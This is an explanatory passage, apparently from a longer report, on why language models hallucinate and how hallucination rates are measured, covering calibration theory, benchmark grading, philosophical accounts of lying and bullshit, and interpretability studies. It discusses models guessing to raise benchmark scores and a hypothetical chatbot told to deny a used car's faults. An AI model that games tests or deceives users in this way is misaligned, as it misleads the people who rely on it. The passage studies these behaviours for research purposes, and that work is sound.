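The bound is informative only if δ is small, and the usual pretraining penalty gives some reason to expect a small δ. Suppose the texts above the threshold have a total probability of 0.6 under the model but 0.7 in the training source. Scaling up the probabilities of these texts by a single factor, and scaling down the others so that the total stays at 1, would reduce the average penalty. If training has already reached the lowest penalty it can, no such improvement remains, so δ should be near zero.

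OpenAI's preprint supports this with charts from the GPT-4 technical report. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Four-option questions are a narrow test, but a small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. The charts also suggest that the theorem may not constrain chatbots, because they have been through post-training and may have a large δ. The bound would then permit them to make few errors or none.

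Kalai and colleagues assume clean training data to make their case harder to prove. If a model must make errors after reading only valid text, it would presumably make more after reading conspiracy theories and mistakes. They make a similar argument about prompts, since real training data does not consist of dialogues with the questions users ask. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorems do not cover messy data.

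Using random errors is a more serious restriction. It suits birthdays, because one wrong date is as plausible as another. In a long biography, a random error might be much easier to detect than the errors a model tends to make. The model could then do well on the Is-It-Valid task and still produce many subtle falsehoods. The theorem would still hold, because it gives only a minimum error rate, but that minimum could be far below the actual rate. Kalai and colleagues also count a biography as one error whether it contains one false date or twenty.

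### What a guess is worth

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Vempala, one of the four researchers, said in a talk on the work with OpenAI that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his co-authors blame grading for the hallucination that remains.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while an abstention earns zero. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and scores better on average whenever c is above zero. Even a birthday guessed at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Specific guesses also have an advantage over vague answers, because "sometime in autumn" may be true but still earn nothing on a question that asks for a date.

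Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The second, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. The average score from answering is

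c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

which is above zero only if c > L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. With a penalty of 3, t is 3/4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80% an answer earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error has the same effect, because a model then does best by answering only when c is greater than t.

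With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Under this rule, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. Such penalties predate language models. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and the American SAT once deducted marks for wrong answers, as some Indian entrance exams have done.

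### Telling the model the rules

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test also state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a mistaken abbreviation does less damage than a mistaken load limit for a lift. When the penalty is not stated, a model that rarely guesses and one that often guesses may each score best under different penalties. Stating it allows one model to adapt to any of them.

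When the instructions stated that only right answers earned credit, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions and reached 21.8% accuracy, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, also from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini's lower score without the instruction had therefore come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a simple method against hallucination look worthwhile. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they agreed, the method kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Where the instructions set no penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

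The table gives the average score per question, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
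| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also removed many errors. The error rate is the first score minus the second, and for Gemini it fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions.

With a stated rule, the method improved all four models at every penalty, including 3 and 9. Without the method, all four scored below zero at those two penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been instructed to answer only when more than 90% confident. The rules did have some effect, since in all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

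The results in the table support penalties more than open rubrics. With a penalty of 1, the method helped every model whether or not the question stated the rule. The benefit depended on stating the rule only when there was no penalty, and the method used there was a different one that never abstained. Open rubrics have a separate benefit, because stating the penalty was enough to raise Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

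Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a scoring rule with their questions. A model could learn to follow stated penalties in a test and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Their experiment compares answers from models that were already trained, so it cannot show whether training with open rubrics would prevent this.

### Whether leaderboards steer developers

The grading argument also depends on developers caring about the tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appeared on four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, a language model marks responses to real user requests out of ten. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even this test may therefore favour a guess over "I don't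 know".

A more recent leaderboard follows similar rules for several of its tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its tests of instruction following, multilingual knowledge and answering questions about images use pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right on the first attempt. An abstention counts as a failure on these tests. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers.

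Some evidence suggests that developers pay attention to these scores. Google and OpenAI report results from many of the same tests when they release models. OpenAI's preprint also quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

Accuracy scores probably make abstention less attractive to developers, but they clearly do not prevent it. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released after o4-mini, scored lower than the older model on SimpleQA because it abstained so often. Anthropic has reported a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Models also differed enormously in how often they classified invented microbes, although their developers faced much the same leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues offer no case in which a leaderboard changed its grading and developers then changed their models, which would be the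 most direct test of their claim.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu and colleagues (2024), reaches its conclusion using a definition that counts most abstentions as failures. OpenAI's preprint argues instead that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. It describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums such as 3 + 8 on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound implies that a language model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must be miscalibrated, but developers don't have to keep a model calibrated after pretraining.

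Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They returned to the framework of Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts, and defined a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that, in this framework, a model with an innovation rate above zero almost certainly hallucinates, calibrated or not, so it can avoid hallucination entirely only by never saying anything new.

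The proof assumes that true statements are rare, with at most K in total, and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. If U is the set of unseen statements, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that chance is at most one in a thousand. The theorem then gives a 95% probability that hallucinations make up at least 98% of the innovation rate, which is the rate at which the model generates unseen statements. More training data does not prevent these hallucinations if the model continues to generate unseen statements.

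Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. They measured how often each model wrote something absent from the reviews (its innovation rate), and had people and language models judge whether the generated texts could pass as reviews. The share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because texts failed for not reading like reviews, rather than for making false claims about the world.

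Das and Srivastava's result is partly compatible with OpenAI's reply, because a model can abstain without innovating if its training data contains "I don't know." The two conflict over the calculator, which can innovate by answering a sum that nobody has written down before and still be right every time. Their second assumption excludes this, because it treats 3 + 8 = 11 and 3 + 8 = 12 as equally likely to be true if neither appears in the training data.

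The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, and most of what people ask a chatbot falls between the two. A model that repeated only what it had read would also be of little use for writing or reasoning. Das and Srivastava's framework leaves out information about which statements are true. They suggest that feedback could help, since people or programs that check a model's new statements supply that information.

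## Whether a model knows that it is making something up

OpenAI's researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew, and it gave three different dates. A person who did this would be lying or bluffing. Whether either word applies to a language model depends on what lying and bluffing require of a speaker, and on whether anything inside the model marks the date as one it never learned.

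### Error, confabulation, bullshit and lies

A speaker makes an honest error when she says something false that she believes to be true. For example, someone who stopped following sport in 2022 might tell a friend that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. A liar, on the usual philosophical definition, says something she believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it.

In psychology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented details and believing them to be real memories, as some patients with memory loss do, with no intent to deceive. Some writers prefer this word to "hallucination" for language models because the models have no senses to mislead them.

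The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. He writes, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may not deceive anyone about the facts or his beliefs. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* applies the distinction to politicians, who lie when they want voters to believe something the politicians know is false, and bullshit when they only want to seem competent and may not know the truth themselves.

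*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) lists four conditions from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. The bullshitter does not care whether the statement is true, does not care what the audience believes about it, intends the audience not to notice the bullshitting, and cannot be lying at the same time. Philosophers have since proposed counterexamples to each condition, but most still accept that bullshit can happen to be true.

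| | What the speaker believes | What the speaker intends |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The statement is true. | To inform |
| Confabulation | The statement is true, although the speaker has invented it. | To inform |
| Bullshit | Possibly nothing either way. | To make an impression, whether or not the statement is true |
| Lie | The statement is false. | To make the listener believe it |

Every row mentions beliefs and intentions, but it is disputed whether language models have any. In *Role-play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds avoid the dispute by describing a chatbot as playing a character. Fisher notes that they carefully distinguish the chatbot, which they call a dialogue agent, from the underlying language model. They also distinguish an agent that makes things up from one that says something false in good faith and from one that plays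 a deceiver.

The invented birthdays are an example of making things up. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it answers "Tokyo", the answer is false but given in good faith. A chatbot plays a deceiver if, for example, its system prompt lists a used car's faults and instructs it to assure buyers that there are none. These descriptions apply to the character the model plays, so they do not require the model itself to believe or want anything.

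The model's outputs should also differ across the three cases. A model tends to change made-up dates when asked again, but it repeats an outdated fact each time. The car seller would presumably stop giving assurances if the operator removed the instruction to hide the faults.

### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, rejected both "lying" and "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Their main argument runs as follows:

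1. A statement is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, so it is indifferent to truth.
4. If it has intentions, they reflect its design, which aims at text that looks like human writing rather than at accuracy. It is again indifferent to truth.
5. ChatGPT's statements are therefore bullshit, including the true ones.

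Hicks and his co-authors call this soft bullshit, as opposed to hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, because its function is to imitate a person and so to pass for something with beliefs to express. They object to the term "hallucination" because it implies that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both true and false statements. They also worry that the metaphor may lead people to expect, mistakenly, that a model will stop inventing things once it has access to real sources.

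The third premise seems too broad, because a rock has no intentions either. The Glasgow philosophers reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. Fisher thinks this is not enough. If stones on a beach happen to spell "hi", nobody has greeted anyone, because no speaker meant anything by it. By the same reasoning, a model without intentions is not a speaker and says nothing, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

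Fisher's solution is to define a kind of bullshitting that does not require a mind. On her definition, a system bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth. Whether a system bullshits therefore depends on how it is built, which a developer can change. If ChatGPT passes a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the distance from their coordinates, Fisher no longer counts the answer as bullshit. Her standard is easy to meet, since the check may rely on poor sources and let falsehoods through.

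Fisher illustrates the possible change with a question about John Major, the former British prime minister. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell in a pond, an event she had never heard of. It said the accident happened in the summer of 1992 and added details such as photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but she adds that other users still got false accounts from similar prompts.

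Routledge (2025) argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that the first premise has a different weakness. Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting because he has no such motive, and neither does a chatbot. The Glasgow philosophers can answer that they deliberately left motives out of their definition of soft bullshit. But their concept then loses much of the moral criticism that made Frankfurt's term useful, and it also covers the actor unless they add that the audience must take the words as fact. Routledge's longer paper, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), criticises Fisher and other respondents for not fully engaging with the argument on its own terms.

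Only the fourth premise can be tested with evidence about models. Routledge compares a language model to a compass, which responds to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. Hicks and his co-authors had already accepted that likely text will be true more often than chance, but they argued that a human bullshitter can also be right much of the time without caring about being right.

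That reply works if developers design chatbots only to produce likely text. This describes pretraining fairly but post-training incompletely. Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, cited in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), states that training on examples of refusals improved the models' factuality scores. Developers who train for this aim partly at accuracy, even if tests that reward guessing work against this aim. The Glasgow philosophers also claim that language models are not designed to represent the world at all. If they are right, it would be surprising to find a signal inside a model that tracks whether it can answer a question correctly.

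### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues describe such a signal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They study features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. Their account of how the model answers or declines has these steps:

1. By default, a circuit inside the model favours declining, as if every name were unfamiliar.
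2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. These features suppress the default, and the model answers.

The mechanism can fail at the third step because a name may be familiar when the fact is not. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may be familiar enough to activate the features even if the model lacks the fact needed to answer a question about him. The features then suppress the refusal, and the model invents an answer by producing a likely continuation. An unfamiliar name would have left the default refusal in place. On this account, moderately famous people are a particular risk because their names appear often in the training data but the model has learned few details about them.

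Ferrando and colleagues measured a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences about them. They labelled an entity "known" if a model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has never encountered.

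At each layer of processing, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Ferrando and colleagues analysed these lists with a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction and b is a constant. Each a measures how strongly its direction is present, and most are zero for any given token. Ferrando and colleagues calculated how often each direction was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between these two rates is the direction's separation score. A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

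To find directions that worked for any kind of entity, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four categories. The best directions appeared in the middle layers. One for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". They also tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The directions for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities less often.

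To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the change. The unaltered model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them. Removing this direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. Random directions served as a comparison.

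Individual answers changed in the same way. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction. It declined to answer a question about a famous player when they added the "unknown" direction.

These results are consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that familiarity influences refusal, but the mechanism may differ. In their account, refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it. Gemma's refusals seem to rely more on a signal of unfamiliarity, since removing that signal had a large effect and adding familiarity had a small one.

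The same directions affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. In Gemma, these heads attended more strongly to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened their attention even to a known name, and adding the "known" direction strengthened it. An unfamiliar name therefore makes a refusal more likely and also reduces the information the model retrieves for its answer.

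Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and that post-training connected this distinction to refusal. If so, the Glasgow philosophers are wrong to infer from the training task that a model represents nothing beyond the form of language. A model can presumably predict text about people better if it separates those it has information about from those it does not.

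More recent work distinguishes familiarity from reliability. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests four Polish models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 well-known names in each group. It measures activations before the model begins its answer. According to its title, the dispersion of these activations separates familiarity with an entity from factual reliability. The Karpathy example would lead one to expect that separation. All of these open models are small, though, and Ferrando and colleagues found weaker steering effects in the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models than in the smallest one.

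### Signs of doubt before an answer

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that would predict whether the answer would be wrong, rather than whether the name in the question was familiar. They compared the activations of a chat model, Gemma 2B, just before right and wrong answers, excluding questions it had declined. They left out basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them.

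One direction was more active before wrong answers and predicted them with an AUROC of 73.2%. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the direction would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, it responded to passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model thus carried some information about its errors before making them, but not enough to predict them reliably.

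Asking a model directly whether it knows something reveals less. Ferrando and colleagues asked whether the model was sure it knew a given player or film, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for entities it did not know. Adding the "unknown" direction to known names made "Yes" less likely, so the familiarity signal somewhat influences what the model reports about itself. Users who rely on these reports would still be misled about most unknown names.

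*Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model has a clear internal representation of whether a question has an answer, but this is separate from its tendency to abstain. The post compares the result to "vincible ignorance", a theological term that it takes to mean knowing the right thing and deciding not to do it. The comparison goes further than the finding, because researchers may be able to read a representation from the activations that the model doesn't use when it replies.

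Attention offers another way to read uncertainty. Hajji and colleagues build on an observation that, in a few attention heads, each new token attends less to the one before it when the model is heading for a wrong answer. The method they adapt, called RAUQ, combines this with the probabilities of the tokens:

cₜ = α × pₜ + (1 − α) × Aₜ × cₜ₋₁

Here cₜ is the confidence assigned to token t, pₜ is the token's probability under the model, and Aₜ is its attention to the previous token. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the token's probability and the confidence carried over from the previous token. Suppose α is 0.5, the token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token had a confidence of 0.8. With attention of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69. If attention falls to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49, although the token's probability is the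 same.

Hajji and colleagues compared versions of this method with others that draw ten answers to each question and measure how much the answers disagree. On six open models, disagreement was a good sign of hallucination when the model answered from memory, but generally a poor one when it had a passage to follow. Averaging attention over the passage worked better when there was one. A plausible reason is that a model can ignore a passage consistently. If a document dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998 every time, its answers agree with each other but contradict the document.

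A model can give consistent answers and be certain of them even when they are false. Simhi and colleagues have worked on separating errors that come from ignorance from errors a model makes despite having the knowledge, and in 2025 they studied fabrications made with high certainty. Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists provide examples of errors made despite knowledge.

Checking whether a model's answers vary across samples will not catch every fabrication. If a model repeats an invention with high probability, its samples will look like those of a model that learned a falsehood from its training data. Training the model to abstain below some level of confidence would also miss these inventions. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing whether the training data contained the falsehood, which outsiders usually cannot check.

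### Which description fits

Honest error best describes a model repeating a falsehood from its training data or an outdated fact. In the Olympics example, the model has learned that Tokyo was the latest host, and there may be no internal difference between that answer and a correct one. Confabulation fits the three birthdays and the Karpathy case, in which the model lacks a fact and makes up a specific answer. The term fits only partly, because a patient who confabulates sincerely believes the invention is a memory, and nobody has shown that a model does anything comparable. When a model chooses the wrong scientist despite having the relevant facts, the mistake is closer to a slip than to any of the four.

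"Bullshit" describes the process behind a statement, so it can apply to the same answers as "confabulation". The term fits a pretrained model that continues text without any check on its truth. It fits a chatbot less well if a signal of unfamiliarity makes the chatbot decline to answer, because whether it states facts then depends partly on whether it has any. Under Fisher's definition, whether a chatbot is bullshitting depends largely on what counts as assessing a statement. The familiarity signal responds to a name before there is a statement to assess, so a chatbot that invents a fact about Karpathy has still skipped the assessment she requires. The signal that predicts errors is closer to an assessment, but it is a weak check if it doesn't stop the wrong answer.

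The claim that a model is lying needs the most evidence. A researcher would have to show that the model represented the particular statement as false, that this representation helped cause the statement, and that the statement's purpose was to make the user believe it. The uncertainty signals show at most that the model lacked good grounds for an answer, which is also true of a student who guesses in an exam. Steering experiments show what causes a refusal, but they don't show that the model has an aim. For example, adding the "known" direction made Gemma invent facts about Wilson Brown without giving it any reason to deceive the person asking.

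The used-car chatbot comes closer to lying, because the faults are in its context and it denies them when instructed to hide them. But the intention to deceive belongs to the operator who wrote the prompt, and the chatbot's behavior fits Shanahan and his co-authors' description of a model playing a deceiver. Fisher imagines a more extreme system that checks its statements and releases only the false ones, which she thinks would be doing something like lying. The familiarity signal in Gemma works in nearly the opposite way, since strengthening the sign that a name is unknown makes the model decline to answer.

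## How hallucination rates are measured

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on one test in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and 13.6% on another, according to Vectara, the software company that runs it. Models answer difficult questions from memory in the first test, AA-Omniscience, and summarise articles in the second. The different tasks explain part of the gap, but the rates also have different denominators. The 88% is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, while the 13.6% is a share of all the summaries it wrote.

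### Four ways to count the same errors

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 60% |
| Errors over all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 30% |
| Errors over attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 10/60 ≈ 17% | 30/90 ≈ 33% |
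| Errors over non-correct responses | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 10/50 = 20% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 40 | 30 |

A developer could publish any of the three error rates as "the hallucination rate". A business can use errors over all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect from a batch. A user can use errors over attempts to judge how far to trust an answer the model gives. Errors over non-correct responses measure how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer.

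This last rate can rank models differently from the other two. Suppose model C gets 90 questions right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. Its error rate is lower than model A's over all questions (8% against 10%) and over attempted questions (8% against 17%). But 80% of its non-correct responses are errors, four times model A's rate, because it almost always guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

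The net score depends on the penalty for an error. If each error subtracts half a point instead of a full one, models A and B both score 45, and with any smaller penalty model B scores higher.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say in *AA-Omniscience* that they chose fields that matter economically, depend on precise facts and increasingly use language models.

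A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative sources and turned each into a question with one short, exact answer. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or about the source rather than the subject. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

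Models answer without documents or search. The prompt tells them that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer, but unlike an open rubric, it does not state a penalty for wrong answers. A separate model then compares each response with the reference answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model responds that it isn't certain, the response counts as an abstention.

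If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers. The net score, at first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The model that abstained most often did so on 58% of the questions.

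Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a score of 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous best, but The Decoder notes that its hallucination rate was the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it didn't answer correctly, it was just as likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining, so it was wrong on about 41% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the first 36 models, 26%, but it answered only 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

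Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, states that a lower rate on this test implies that a model either knows more or is better at recognising when it is unsure. A lower rate doesn't imply that a model knows more, because the formula leaves out correct answers. News reports have also misread the denominator. The Decoder describes the rate as the share of false responses among incorrect attempts, which would always be 100%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a version of Grok hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. That figure is a percentage of the model's non-correct responses, so it hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions.

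### The new version and its results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy for current models, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, replaced a Google model as the grader. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the questions have changed.

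In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. In the table below, entries with "about", "under" or "at most" are calculated from the published figures and the formulas.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Errors over all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
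|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | under 50% | about 2–4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable gives the most correct answers but is wrong more than four times as often as Carbon. Argon's accuracy must be under 50%, because it makes so few errors that a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three, where the lowest score is 46.

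Voss reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Carbon without naming a setting. The results page lists 11% for Carbon at its high setting and 4% for Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models or used a result from another setting. The 11% figure is the better one to cite because it comes from the company that ran the test.

### Faithfulness to a document

Vectara's leaderboard tests how faithfully a model summarises an article when told to use only the information in it. A detection program called HHEM, which Vectara also sells, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5.

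Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate, so it also publishes an answer rate. Suppose a model refuses to summarise 100 of 1,000 articles, and 45 of its 900 summaries are judged to contain hallucinations. Its hallucination rate is 5% and its answer rate is 90%. A model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles, and the answer rate shows how often it refuses.

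As with the BBC summaries, true additions can count as hallucinations. RAGTruth, a similar test, has the same rule but has human annotators mark each unsupported passage. Agnimo and colleagues use RAGTruth and count a response as hallucinated if it contains even one such passage.

The AI Index reports hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on Vectara's leaderboard, and 22% to 94% for 26 models on the first version of AA-Omniscience. It warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. Copying facts from an article is easier than recalling obscure ones, and the Vectara range covers only the best models. Vectara also divides hallucinations by all summaries, whereas AA-Omniscience divides them by non-correct responses only. A model that writes 96 faithful summaries and 4 unfaithful ones has a rate of 4% on Vectara's leaderboard, but would have a rate of 100% under the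 AA-Omniscience formula.

The two tests can also rank models differently. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-lowest hallucination rate in the first results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). On Vectara's leaderboard, its rate was above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. A model that often abstains when it lacks a fact may still add unsupported details to a summary.

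Vectara's rates from different years are not comparable either. It replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates were higher on the new set, especially for long or complex articles. The AI Index gives a range of 1.3% to 2.9% for the previous year's top models and says this year's results cover different models. Although it describes the articles as news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, its figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matches Vectara's result on the new set. This year's rates therefore appear to come from the new set, and harder articles probably explain much of the increase.

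### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of facts, and a single mark of right or wrong tells a reader little about it. FActScore, a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each fact separately:

1. A model writes a biography of a named person.
2. Annotators or a language model split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
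3. Annotators or a program check each statement against Wikipedia.
4. The score for the biography is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. The model's overall score is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write.

For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1869, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, birth year and prizes. She was born in 1867, so Wikipedia supports two of the three and the sentence scores 67%. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% overall when people checked them in 2023.

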